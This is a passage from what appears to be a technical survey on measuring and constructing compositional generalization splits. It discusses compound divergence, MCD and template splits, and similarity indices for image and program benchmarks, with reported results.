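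In the same study, compound divergence is surprisingly low for CoGnition, a translation benchmark whose designers deliberately put new phrases in the test sentences. It is 0.47, lower than for any of the random Europarl splits. One likely reason is that CoGnition has only about 1,700 different lemmas, compared with about 30,000 in Europarl, so the same pairs of words recur more often. Another is that its designers combined longer phrases, whereas Moisio and colleagues counted pairs of words. A phrase can be new even if every directly related pair of words in it is familiar.

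A compound divergence of 0.5 is far above chance in CFQ but roughly at chance level in Europarl. A divergence value therefore needs a baseline from the same dataset, calculated with the same compounds and test set size.

### What the formulas leave out

The Chernoff coefficient uses only each compound's share of the training and test sets. An unseen "jump around right" therefore counts the same whether training contains "walk around right" or nothing like it. Similarity still has some indirect effect, because two large compounds may contain the same smaller one, which adds to the overlap. For images, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* controls similarity directly by fixing the minimum number of attribute values that a test item shares with its closest training item.

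The formula also does not account for the size of a compound, so a new combination of two rules enters the sum in the same way as a new combination of ten. Goodwin and colleagues suspected that this might explain why CFQ splits with equal divergence differed so much in difficulty. They sorted grammatical constructions by size and used another measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, to compare training and test at each size. The distances generally grew with size, but they were similar for all three of the splits with the highest compound divergence. The proportion of test constructions that never occurred in training was also similar across these splits, so size did not explain the differences in difficulty.

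Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, raise two more fundamental objections. The first is that the measure considers only inputs or only outputs, whereas compositionality traditionally concerns the relation between them. This is not quite accurate for CFQ, whose graphs include the rules for both. But the formula only compares frequencies. If we replaced every correct answer in a dataset with a random string and kept the recorded compounds, the divergence would be the same, although no rule would connect the inputs to the outputs. So researchers have to establish separately that the task is compositional.

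Their second objection is that compound divergence can rise even as the test gets easier for the model. They kept a test set fixed and varied the training data. In one case, they added up to 90 invented verbs that behave just like "walk" to a version of SCAN, while keeping the total amount of training data about the same. Atom and compound divergence both increased, which follows from the formula. If the test compounds fall from all of the training data to a tenth of it, with their proportions unchanged, compound divergence rises from 0 to 0.21 for the same test set. Yet the added verbs give the model more evidence that verbs are interchangeable, and accuracy on the held-out verb rose along with the divergence. Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is "too vague to be used as a general method" for assessing splits.

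The objection applies strongly to comparisons of training sets that differ in variety, but less to how Keysers and colleagues used the measure. They compared splits of a single dataset, with training sets of equal size and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. Moisio and colleagues accept that in those experiments a higher compound divergence mostly meant more unseen combinations.

### Other ways to measure the difference

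Recent work still measures units and combinations separately but uses other distances. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how one distribution differs from another, in its experiments on chains of functions. The paper calculates it once for how often each function occurs at each position and once for how often each pair of functions occurs.

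*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) connects the differences to a model's errors by a proof. Its instructions are sequences of subtasks. Let p be the training distribution, q the test distribution, and M an upper limit on the loss, which is the penalty for an error. The gap Δ between the model's average loss in training and in the test then satisfies

|Δ| ≤ M · (‖q(l_i) − p(l_i)‖₁ + E‖q(l_−i | l_i) − p(l_−i | l_i)‖₁ + E‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖₁).

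The double bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and E stands for an average over the training distribution. The first term measures how the frequency of a single subtask, l_i, changes between training and test, much like atom divergence. The second measures how the other subtasks, l_−i, change when that subtask stays the same, so it corresponds to compound divergence. The third measures how the robot's situation and actions, z and a, change when the instructions are identical.

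If all three terms are small, the model cannot do much worse in the test than in training. Compound divergence gives no such guarantee. The inequality only limits how large the gap between training and test can be, so a model that has learned the right rules may have no gap even when the second term is large.

The two approaches also treat rare compounds differently. In the example with "walk twice" and "jump twice", raising the share of "jump twice" in training from zero to 1% lowers the compound divergence from 0.46 to 0.13, but lowers the sum of absolute differences only from 1.00 to 0.98.

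## Ways of building the splits

Atom and compound divergence describe an existing split, but building one requires a rule for assigning each example to the training or test set. The simplest rule assigns examples by whether they contain a particular word or phrase. The most automated is an algorithm that assigns examples one at a time and recalculates both divergences at every step.

### Holding out a word or a phrase

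In SCAN's jump split, every command that contains "jump" goes into the test set, except "jump" on its own. The split is easy to build, but it mixes two difficulties, recombining familiar words and learning a new one quickly. Lake and Baroni found that a trained network represented "run" much like "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump", which appeared in training only on its own, resembled no other command's. *Rearranging the Familiar* therefore argues that the networks failed less at recombination than at learning a new word quickly.

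The alternative in that paper is to hold out phrases made entirely of words that appear often in training. The table shows four such splits of SCAN, with "[verb]" standing for "jump", "walk", "run" or "look". The accuracies are for a recurrent network that scored 99.8% on a random split.

| Held out of training | Examples of what training still contains | Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
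| "jump around right" | "jump around left", "walk around right" | 1,173 | 98.4% |
| "[verb] right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 4,476 | 23.5% |
| "[verb] opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 4,476 | 47.6% |
| "[verb] around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 4,476 | 2.5% |

The first and last rows both test "around right". In the first, the training data includes the phrase with three other verbs, and the network extends it to "jump" almost without error. In the last, the training data never includes "around" and "right" together, and the network almost always fails. Dessì and Baroni explain that this is harder because "right" modifies a verb but "around" modifies "right", so the model has to apply one function to another. Long outputs cannot fully explain the difficulty, because the network also did badly on "[verb] right", which is shorter than training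 phrases such as "run opposite right".

A hand-made split only works if the builder removes every command containing the held-out phrase from the training set. In a further experiment, the researchers took the last split and put some commands with "look around right" back into training. With 64 of them, accuracy on "jump around right" rose to about 70%, and with all of the roughly 1,100 it was nearly perfect. Keysers and colleagues repeated this with three other networks, and putting back a single command was enough for 100% accuracy.

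Hand-made splits can also differ in more than the phrase they hold out. Holding out "turn left" leaves 94% of SCAN's commands for training, whereas holding out "jump" leaves 63%, so comparing the two scores partly means comparing different training sets.

### Splitting by length

A length split puts short examples in the training set and long ones in the test set. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni trained on the 16,990 commands that require at most 22 actions and tested on the other 3,920, which require 24 to 48. For example, the test command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" requires 25 actions.

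Splitting by output length puts shorter examples in training and longer ones in the test, which can create new combinations without the builder choosing them. In SCAN, with the verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump", every command that joins "around … twice" to "opposite … thrice" takes 25 actions, which is over the limit for training. But the test also requires longer outputs than any the model saw in training. Lake and Baroni's best network on this split got 20.8% of the commands right. When they prevented it from stopping before it reached the correct number of actions, its accuracy rose to 60.2%, so many of its errors came from stopping too early. Another network improved only from 13.8% to 23.6% with the same help, so the same split can expose different weaknesses in different models.

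The builder also has to decide whether to measure length in words or actions. "Jump around left thrice" has only four words but requires 24 actions, so it belongs in the test set if we count actions and in the training set if we count words.

### Template splits

A template split puts all examples with the same output pattern in either the training set or the test set. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues introduced it for database queries, so that a system could not pass by filling new names into queries it knew from training. If the training questions ask which courses a certain professor teaches and which courses meet on Fridays, the system should also be able to find that professor's Friday courses.

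They built the split in four steps:

1. They rewrote all queries in a standard form, for instance with the conditions in alphabetical order.
2. They searched by hand for questions with the same meaning but different queries. In ATIS, a collection of questions about flights, they found 141 groups of these.
3. They replaced the names and values in each query with variables.
4. They treated queries that were now identical as a single query and assigned it at random, with all its questions, to training, validation or test.

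The first two steps matter because SQL allows many ways of writing the same query. Without them, two versions of one query could be counted as different templates, with one placed in the training set and the other in the test set.

The split is stricter when the builder blanks out more of each query. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues left table and column names in place. A query for the rivers that cross Florida and a query for the cities in Alabama therefore count as different, although both select one column from one table where another column has a given value. GeoQuery, a collection of 877 questions about American geography, has 246 distinct queries by this standard, but only 98 patterns when those names are blanked out too. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) uses the stricter version, so the same query structure cannot appear in both the training and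 test sets, even with different tables.

A template split also depends on the output language. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* uses GeoQuery with FunQL instead of SQL, which required a new template split because queries with different SQL templates could have the same FunQL template.

Template splits have remained in use for evaluating large language models. *Battle of the Large Language Models* (2023), which compares six models including ChatGPT and LLaMA, uses the splits of Finegan-Dollak and colleagues for the same reason they were designed. The main gap in template splits is that the four steps don't guarantee that every atom in the test set, such as a column name or SQL function, also occurs in training.

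### The MCD algorithm

The methods so far all start from one visible feature of the examples. Keysers and colleagues instead search for a split with the highest possible compound divergence and a very low atom divergence, which they call a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty training set and an empty test set, and choose a target for each divergence.
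2. Pick the first example at random.
3. Add examples to the two sets alternately, keeping the desired ratio between their sizes. Each time, choose the example that keeps both divergences as close as possible to their targets.
4. At some steps, remove an example that is already in one of the sets.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with other random choices to get further splits.

A dataset of four commands illustrates this: "walk twice", "walk thrice", "jump twice" and "jump thrice". The words are the atoms and the whole commands are the compounds. The target is an atom divergence of 0 and a compound divergence of 1. If "walk twice" goes into training first, placing any of the other three in the test set would give a compound divergence of 1, so the choice depends on atom divergence. "Jump thrice" shares no word with "walk twice" and would give an atom divergence of 1. "Jump twice" and "walk thrice"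 each share one word with it and would give 0.5, which is closer to the target.

Suppose the algorithm puts "jump twice" in the test set. The next command goes into the training set. Adding "walk thrice" would give an atom divergence of 0.65 and adding "jump thrice" would give 0.29, so the algorithm adds "jump thrice". "Walk thrice" then goes into the test set, and the atom divergence drops to 0. Both sets now contain each of the four words once, but they have no command in common. If the algorithm had picked "jump twice" first, it would have put that command in the training set.

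This kind of algorithm is called greedy because it takes the best next step without looking ahead. The removals reduce the risk that early choices in a large dataset leave the algorithm with a split that no single addition improves, even though a much better one exists.

Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence at or below 0.02. They used 40% of the data for training and 10% for validation and test combined. For CFQ, this came to about 96,000 questions for training and about 12,000 each for validation and test. They left the other half of the data unused because, in informal trials, this gave a good balance between high compound divergence and a large training set.

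The algorithm can also target a lower compound divergence, which gives a kind of control that hand-made splits don't offer. Keysers and colleagues made at least three splits at each divergence value from zero to the maximum, in steps of 0.1, so they could plot accuracy against divergence.

They advise against tuning a model's settings on the validation set. It has the same distribution as the test set, so the settings would suit that particular kind of new combination. They tuned their own models on a random split.

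### How the methods compare on CFQ

For CFQ, Keysers and colleagues built splits of the same size by several methods and measured them all. They split by length and by pattern twice, once using the English questions and once using the database queries. In the length split by query, training contains queries with up to seven conditions and the test contains longer ones. The two right-hand columns of the table show the proportion of the test's query patterns that also occur in training, and the ratio of the average query length in training to the average in the test.

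| Split | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | Test query patterns seen in training | Relative length of training queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 72.6% | 1.01 |
| Query length | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.0% | 0.49 |
| Question length | 0.047 | 0.062 | 28.5% | 0.58 |
| Query pattern | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.0% | 0.98 |
| Question pattern | 0.000 | 0.005 | 63.6% | 1.03 |
| MCD, first split | 0.020 | 0.694 | 7.9% | 0.73 |
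| MCD, second split | 0.020 | 0.713 | 2.3% | 0.84 |
| MCD, third split | 0.020 | 0.704 | 3.4% | 0.81 |

CFQ's template split divides the data by query pattern. Its compound divergence is close to zero because CFQ has almost 35,000 query patterns. When so many patterns are randomly assigned to the training or test set, the smaller combinations of rules inside them spread almost evenly over both. In SCAN, the same method gives a divergence of 0.221, probably because SCAN has far fewer patterns. The strength of a template split therefore depends on the dataset, and we have to measure it for each one.

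The split by query length has a compound divergence of 0.176. It is also a template split, since a query with more than seven conditions cannot have the same pattern as a shorter one. But its atom divergence is 0.033, above the limit of 0.02, and its training queries are on average half as long as its test queries. A low score could therefore have at least three causes: the unseen patterns, the difference in atom distribution, and the longer queries.

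The MCD splits reach a compound divergence of about 0.70. At least 92% of the query patterns in their test sets are absent from training, so they also cover most of what a template split tests. However, some compounds still occur in both the training and test sets, and the training queries are only 73% to 84% as long as the test queries.

Unlike the other methods, the MCD algorithm produces training and test questions that a reader cannot tell apart. Keysers and colleagues printed 20 random questions from each side of their first MCD split. For example, "What Mexican person did a film producer employ?" is from the training set, and "Was Luke Larkin Music an art director's employer?" is from the test set. A model therefore cannot fail simply because the test questions look strange.

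### Data that no grammar generated

The MCD algorithm requires a list of the atoms and compounds in every example. CFQ has a record of them because a program generated the dataset. For questions, speeches or videos that people produced, the builder has to identify the atoms and compounds some other way.

*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* takes the atoms and compounds from the output, because a query language has a known syntax even when people wrote the questions. The method is called target maximum compound divergence (TMCD), where "target" means the output. For GeoQuery, a compound is a FunQL symbol combined with a symbol directly below it in the query's tree. For Spider, a collection of questions about many different databases, the atoms are the words and signs of SQL, and the compounds come from a parse of the query.

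The algorithm begins with a random split and swaps examples between the two sets until every atom occurs at least once in training. It then swaps pairs of examples that raise the compound divergence while keeping every atom in training, and stops when it finds no more. The table compares the resulting splits with other splits of the same data, using T5-Base, a pretrained language model with 220 million parameters that the researchers trained further on each split.

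| Dataset | Split | Compound divergence | Test examples with an unseen atom | T5-Base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | Random | 0.03 | 1.4% | 91.1% |
| GeoQuery | Template | 0.07 | 0.9% | 87.0% |
| GeoQuery | Length | 0.17 | 4.3% | 39.1% |
| GeoQuery | TMCD | 0.19 | 0% | 54.3% |
| Spider | Random | 0.03 | 6.2% | 82.0% |
| Spider | Template | 0.08 | 30.3% | 59.2% |
| Spider | Length | 0.08 | 27.4% | 49.0% |
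| Spider | TMCD | 0.18 | 0% | 60.9% |

The TMCD splits have the highest compound divergence on both datasets, but the length splits are harder. On Spider, the template split is about as hard as the TMCD split, although its divergence is less than half as high. Unseen atoms are one reason, since T5-Base got 53.9% of the template split's test examples with an unseen atom right, compared with 61.6% of the others. But 61.6% is still less than one percentage point above its score on the TMCD split, so unseen atoms alone do not explain why the two splits are about equally hard.

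A single occurrence in training is also a low bar for calling an atom familiar. T5-Base got 201 of GeoQuery's 440 TMCD test questions wrong, and in 53% of these cases the correct query contained an atom that appeared in only one training example. Other errors look more like failures of recombination. In 26% of the wrong answers, some of which also involved a rare atom, the first mistake came where the correct symbol had never followed the previous two symbols in training. For example, the correct query for "How many states are next to major rivers" has "river" directly after "major". In training, "major" was followed by "intersection" 28 times and never by "river", and the model wrote "intersection".

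Moisio and colleagues took their units from the input. From Europarl, they drew 300,000 English sentences of at most 30 words and used a parser to find the grammatical relations in them. After they had excluded very common and very rare words, about 8,000 atoms and 400,000 compounds remained. The public code for the experiments stores the number of each atom and compound in every sentence. The algorithm then places one sentence at a time so as to maximise

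score = −|c − D_C| − D_A,

where c is the target for compound divergence, and D_C and D_A are the compound and atom divergence of the split so far. This formula has no fixed limit for atom divergence. A gain of 0.05 in compound divergence towards its target would make up for a rise of 0.05 in atom divergence. In practice the atoms stayed well balanced, and the splits with a compound divergence of 1.0 had an atom divergence of at most 0.002.

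For comparison, Moisio and colleagues used the same algorithm to make splits with a compound divergence of 0.10 and an atom divergence of 0.01. These splits are a better control than a random split of Europarl, whose atoms are much less balanced. They trained translation systems from scratch on both kinds of split and scored the translations by how many short strings of characters and words they shared with a reference translation. Scores were about 4% to 8% lower on the high-divergence splits than on the low-divergence ones. German had the largest drop, from 54.2 to 50.1, and Finnish the smallest, from 50.5 to 48.3.

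The drop is small partly because the excluded words did not count, so many word pairs in the test sentences were still familiar. Another reason is that the score, unlike exact match, gives credit for partly correct translations. Sentence length cannot explain the drop, because it was almost the same in both kinds of split. Even so, Moisio and colleagues say they have not conclusively established that the splits test compositional generalisation.

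*Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* applies the idea to video. Its dataset, CompAct, comes from 100 hours of film that people in 45 kitchens recorded from their own point of view. A model receives three short clips with descriptions and has to predict the description of the fourth, such as "cut celery". The atoms are classes of verbs and nouns. At each step, the algorithm picks one of the two sets at random and adds the example that gives the highest compound divergence while keeping atom divergence below its limit. If no example meets that limit, the algorithm adds the one with the highest compound divergence regardless of atom divergence. The final dataset has 4,407 training, 2,184 validation and 2,175 test examples.

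The best model, which used features from the pretrained network ImageBind, predicted 9.5% of the test descriptions exactly, compared with 22.6% on a random split. Both scores are low, as expected, because a cook's next step is uncertain, so the difference between them is more informative than either score alone.

The builders made part of the task easier by keeping only examples in which the noun of the fourth description had already appeared in the first three. Repeating the most recent noun gave the right noun 57% of the time, compared with 45% for the best trained model. A model can therefore answer correctly by predicting the verb and copying the noun.

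### What a builder has to trade

A split with high compound divergence leaves less data for training. Most examples contain many compounds, and a single sentence may contain some that the algorithm has kept for training and others that it has kept for the test. Such a sentence adds to the overlap whichever set it is placed in, so a builder who wants high divergence has to leave it out. Keysers and colleagues could discard half of CFQ and still have enough training data. They found that accuracy levels off at about 80,000 training questions, fewer than the 96,000 they used, and in SCAN at about 6,000 of 8,000. GeoQuery has fewer than 900 questions, too few to discard many. Its TMCD split uses 440 examples for training and 440 for the test, which may be one reason why the divergence reaches only 0.19.

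Atoms are hard to control strictly in natural data. Balancing them between training and test sets requires each atom to occur often, but most words in ordinary language are rare, and a word that occurs only once can be in only one of the two sets. CFQ avoids this problem because it has few atoms. Moisio and colleagues kept the full vocabulary in the sentences but left part of it out of the calculation, and TMCD requires only that each atom occur at least once in training.

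CompAct merges words into classes, so that "slice", "dice" and "chop" all count as "cut", and "cheddar" and "parmesan" both count as "cheese". "Dice parmesan" is therefore not a new combination for a model trained on "slice cheddar". The merging can also hide an unfamiliar atom, because the class "cheese" may be common in training even if the word "paneer" never occurs there.

All the automated methods assume the builder controls the training data, but this is rarely the case with pretrained models. Moisio and colleagues suggest that one could leave a training corpus as it is and select only the test sentences, but they expect this would make the desired divergences harder to reach.

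## How new an unseen combination is

A combination that never occurs in training can still closely resemble the training data. For example, two SCAN test sets consisted entirely of unseen combinations. A recurrent network handled "jump around right" almost perfectly when the training data included "around right" with other verbs, but it nearly always failed when "around" and "right" never appeared together in training.

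Researchers have developed two exact ways to describe how new an unseen combination is. For images, they count the attribute values that test and training items share. For programs, they compare small connected pieces of code.

### Counting shared attribute values

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues developed the account for images in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. Each image has I attributes that the model has to name, such as size, shape and colour. For a given test image, we find the training image that shares the most attribute values with it and call the number of shared values κ. The compositional similarity index c is a lower limit on κ that the researcher sets for the whole split:

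c ≤ κ ≤ I − 1.

The upper limit is I − 1 because an image that shares all its values with a training image is not a new combination. Earlier studies set only this upper limit. Some tested at κ = 1 and others at κ = I − 1, so their results were hard to compare even though all of them tested unseen combinations.

The algorithm for building a split with a chosen c works as follows:

1. For each attribute, choose one or more values to restrict.
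2. List every group of c + 1 attributes.
3. For each group, remove from training every image that has restricted values for all the attributes in the group.
4. Use the removed images as the test set.

Suppose there are three sizes, three shapes and three colours, which gives 27 combinations. The restricted values are "small", "cube" and "blue". With c = 2, there is only one group of three attributes, so the algorithm removes only the small blue cube. With c = 1, there are three groups of two attributes, so it removes every combination with at least two restricted values.

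| c | Images removed from training | Number out of 27 | What training never shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Those with all three restricted values | 1 | A small blue cube |
| 1 | Those with at least two | 7 | Any small cube, small blue object or blue cube |
| 0 | Those with at least one | 19 | Anything small, cubic or blue |

With c = 2, training still contains small red cubes, small blue balls and large blue cubes, so the model has seen every pair of values in the test image. With c = 1, it has seen each value but none of the three restricted pairs. With c = 0, it has not seen the restricted values, so the test measures extrapolation.

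### Storing two attributes as one

The difference between c = 2 and c = 1 matters because a network can pass the easier test, c = 2, without separating all the attributes. Suppose it represents size and shape together, with one internal code for "small cube" and another for "large ball", and represents colour separately. With c = 2, it learns the code for "small cube" from red and green examples and learns "blue" from other objects. It can then combine the two to name a small blue cube. With c = 1, no small cube occurs in training, so the network never learns a code for one. A network that represents each attribute separately could pass both tests.

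*Lost in Latent Space* (2022) describes an experiment in which Montero and colleagues tested variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. The networks they tested kept the image's attributes largely separate in those numbers. The networks succeeded when training left out one full combination of all the attributes, but failed when it left out all combinations of certain values of a few attributes.

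However, the definition of c is looser than the algorithm. If we remove only the three small cubes from the 27 combinations, each one still shares two values with the large cube of the same color in training, so κ is 2 for every test image, as it is for the small blue cube in the c = 2 split. Yet a network that stores size and shape as a single feature would fail because its training images include no small cubes. The algorithm ensures that every group of c values in a test image occurs together somewhere in training, which rules out this split for c = 2.

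*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) uses coloured digits on coloured backgrounds and holds out four pairs of digit colour and background colour for all ten digits. For example, training contains cyan 3s on other backgrounds but no cyan digits on deep red. The paper also uses photographs of faces labelled with 14 yes-or-no attributes, such as "smiling" and "wavy hair". It holds out 23 of 74 combinations of these attributes, each of which differs from some training combination in only one attribute. The held-out digits and faces are therefore both one attribute away from their nearest training examples. Each held-out digit image contains a pair of colours that is absent from training, but we can't tell from the one-attribute difference whether the held-out faces contain any new pair of attribute values.

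A split can also mix degrees of novelty. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) measured the novelty of each combination separately, by counting the attributes in which it differs from the closest training combination. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to draw circles and triangles in two colours and two sizes. The training set contained four of the eight combinations, a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one attribute, which was enough to show the effect of changing each attribute. Of the other four, three differ from a training combination in one attribute and the small blue triangle differs in two. The algorithm for c = 1 would produce this split.

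Okawa and colleagues found that their model learned to draw combinations one attribute away from the training data before those two attributes away. They scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. If all three probabilities rise from 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.51 to 0.86. Steady progress on single attributes can therefore look like a sudden gain in the ability to combine them.

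### Results from more than 5,000 vision models

Camposampiero and colleagues tested their index on six image datasets with three to six attributes. Five contain computer-generated images, and the sixth, MPI3D, contains photographs of a robot arm holding simple objects. They trained more than 5,000 networks, from simple ones to convolutional networks and vision Transformers. A prediction counted as correct only if it got every attribute of the image right.

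The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, rounded to whole percentages. The column for familiar combinations comes from new images in the c = 1 experiment.

| Dataset | Attributes | Familiar combinations | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 5 | 100 | 0 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| dSprites | 4 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 88 | 85 | – | – |
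| CLEVR | 4 | 100 | 0 | 34 | 56 | 81 | – | – |
| MPI3D | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 | 52 | 95 | 56 | 95 |
| I-RAVEN | 3 | 100 | 0 | 28 | 41 | – | – | – |
| Cars3D | 3 | 92 | 0 | 39 | 51 | – | – | – |

At c = 0, practically every network on every dataset scored zero. Accuracy usually rose with c, sometimes very sharply between c = 1 and c = 2. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes at different sizes and positions, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 25% to 88% between those two values. Whether a study concludes that the network recombines attributes well could therefore depend on which value of c it reports.

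The pattern also held in a messier version of MPI3D, where a tenth of the training images had two wrong labels and two of the attributes had no labels. ResNet-50 scored 0%, 38%, 58% and 75% as c rose from 0 to 3.

Camposampiero and colleagues attribute the effect of c entirely to similarity because they aimed to train on about 60% of each dataset at every value of c. Keeping that proportion required them to restrict more values as c rose. On Shapes3D, the c = 0 split restricts one value of each attribute. The c = 4 split restricts eight of ten floor colours, eight of ten wall colours, nine of ten object colours, seven of eight sizes and three of four shapes.

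On MPI3D, they couldn't keep the test set's share of the combinations constant. By the ranges they list, it is about 26% at c = 3, 41% at c = 4 and 29% at c = 5. This may help explain why accuracy drops from 95% to 56% and then returns to 95%. The same dip occurs for almost every kind of network they tested, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training. Accuracy can evidently depend on how much data a split removes, as well as on how similar the remaining data is to the test set.

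### Does separating the attributes help?

If networks fail at c = 1 because they store attributes together, a network that has to keep them apart should do better. Camposampiero and colleagues tested this by training a separate ResNet-18 for each attribute. The table compares these networks with a single ResNet-18 at c = 1.

| Dataset | One network for all attributes | A separate network for each |
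|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 85% | 96% |
| MPI3D | 42% | 71% |
| dSprites | 21% | 61% |
| I-RAVEN | 11% | 76% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 47% |
| CLEVR | 25% | 54% |

Separate networks helped on every dataset, which supports the explanation. But they were still far from perfect on most of them, so merged attributes can't be the whole problem. For example, a network trained only to name shapes may still rely on size if certain shapes never occur in certain sizes.

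Separate networks also add between 300% and 600% to the number of trained values. The researchers therefore designed a network that separates the attributes only in its first layer and shares the remaining layers. This design added at most 16% to the number of trained values and raised accuracy over the ordinary network by 23 percentage points on average.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) studied pretrained vision models, which convert an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers trained simple classifiers on embeddings from 10% of all attribute combinations and tested them on unseen combinations. Accuracy was higher when the embeddings were closer to a sum of separate contributions, one for each attribute. This is a correlation across models and datasets, so it doesn't show that the additive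 structure caused the higher accuracy.

### Pairs of attributes

Researchers had previously tested attributes in pairs, training a new network for each pair. With five attributes, this takes ten networks, whereas the algorithm of Camposampiero and colleagues needs one. They ran both tests, training more than 3,600 networks for the pairwise one alone. Accuracy was 11.6% lower on average with their method at c = 1 than with the pairwise method. They expected this because their method removed about 40% of the data instead of 10% and the networks had to name more attributes. Both methods ranked the families of networks similarly.

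In the pairwise tests, scores also depended on which attributes a split combined. Shape and size were hard to recombine on every dataset that had both. On dSprites, where this was the only pair tested, all but two of the 18 single networks scored below 1% on new combinations, although most were perfect on familiar ones. On Shapes3D, the best single network averaged 94% over all pairs. All these tests have c = 1, so c alone doesn't predict the score.

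The position of the restricted values can matter too. If a split restricts the largest sizes, the network has to go beyond the sizes it has seen with a given shape. If it restricts a size in the middle of the range, the network may be able to estimate the answer from the sizes on either side. Camposampiero and colleagues kept this position fixed in their experiments.

### Holding out pairs of grammar rules

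Programs have no fixed list of attributes, so counting shared values doesn't work. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, looked instead for features that make a single test example difficult. They studied semantic parsing by further training four pretrained language models, two sizes each of T5 and BART, on each split. Their tests covered artificial and human-written requests about flights, people, animals and other subjects. No test program occurred in training.

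Template splits were used for some datasets. The grammar split was introduced for COVR, an artificial dataset of questions and statements about animals in images. It holds out chosen pairs of the grammar rules that generate the programs. Every example that uses both rules of a pair goes into the test set, while the training set still contains examples that use each rule without the other.

Suppose a grammar has two rules for joining statements, one with "and" and one with "or", and two rules for forming a statement, one for statements such as "there is a dog" and one for comparing two counts. This gives four pairs of rules. A builder can hold out a single pair, such as "or" with "there is", or every pair that includes a particular rule. Bogin and colleagues discarded splits in which a test symbol never occurred in training, and kept 124 splits of COVR. A grammar split can remove one structure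 from training completely, whereas a template split assigns patterns at random.

For the four models tested, the difficulty of an example depends mostly on the example itself and the training data, rather than on the model. On the five sets of tests, all four models were right or all four were wrong on 75% to 87% of the examples. If models with the same accuracies had made their mistakes independently, this would have happened on only 16% to 57%. All four are pretrained Transformers, so some of the agreement could come from what they have in common.

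### The least familiar structure decides

Bogin and colleagues represent a program as a tree. In count(find(dog)), "count" is the parent of "find", which is the parent of "dog". A local structure is a small connected piece of this tree, such as a parent with its child or two neighbouring children of the same parent. They tried pieces of up to two, three and four symbols.

A new local structure may not be difficult if training contains a similar one. Two structures count as similar only if they have the same form and differ in a single symbol. Their similarity is the average overlap between the two symbols' contexts in training, taken over four kinds of neighbour (parents, children, left siblings and right siblings). For each kind, we calculate the overlap by dividing the number of symbols that are neighbours of both symbols by the number that are neighbours of at least one.

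Suppose the test program contains "or" with the child "exists", which never occurs in training. Training does contain "or" with "most" and "and" with "exists". Leaving siblings aside, we can compare the new structure with each of them:

| Closest structures in training | Symbols to compare | Overlap of parents | Overlap of children | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "or" with "most" | "exists" and "most" | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
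| "and" with "exists" | "or" and "and" | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0.75 |

The better match has a similarity of 0.75, so this is the value for the new structure. A structure that occurs in training has a value of 1, and one with no similar structure has a value of 0. The easiness of the whole program p is the lowest value among its structures:

easiness(p) = min_s max_t sim(s, t).

The variable s runs over the local structures in the test program, and t runs over those in the training programs. If every other structure in our program is familiar, the program's easiness is 0.75. If it also contains a structure whose best match is only 0.2, the program's easiness is 0.2, however familiar the rest are.

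### How well the rule predicts errors

Bogin and colleagues tested how well the rule's easiness score for each example predicted whether most of the four models got it right. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the percentage chance that the rule gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example that most models got right than to a randomly chosen one that they didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 50, and perfect prediction gives 100.

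The table compares local structures of different sizes with two simpler rules. One applies the same method to adjacent symbols in the written program, and the other uses only the program's length.

| Dataset | Two symbols | Up to three | Up to four | Adjacent in the text | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVR | 93.3 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 88.5 | 49.7 |
| Overnight, artificial requests | 84.6 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 58.2 | 45.9 |
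| Overnight, human-written requests | 67.9 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| Schema2QA | 78.9 | 81.6 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 43.4 |
| ATIS | 75.8 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 47.4 |

Bogin and colleagues report AUC scores from 78.4 to 93.3, using the best structure size for each dataset. Someone applying the rule to a new dataset wouldn't know that size in advance. With structures of up to three symbols throughout, the scores range from 74.8 to 93.1, still well above both simpler rules on every dataset.

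The rule works less well on human-written requests. It is based only on the programs, so it can't detect ambiguous or unusual wording, which may cause a model to fail even when every structure in the program is familiar. Similarity also mattered more on some datasets than others. When the researchers treated every unseen pair of symbols as equally difficult, the AUC fell from 93.3 to 85.1 on COVR but hardly changed on Schema2QA.

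The models' mistakes give more direct evidence. One test statement was that either there are more dogs than white animals or there is a dog. The correct program had "exists" under "or", a pair that never appeared in training. All four models wrote the program correctly up to that point, then each produced a different wrong symbol. On COVR, 76.5% of the wrong programs that should have contained an unseen pair had their first error at such a pair. On the other datasets, only 28% to 45% did.

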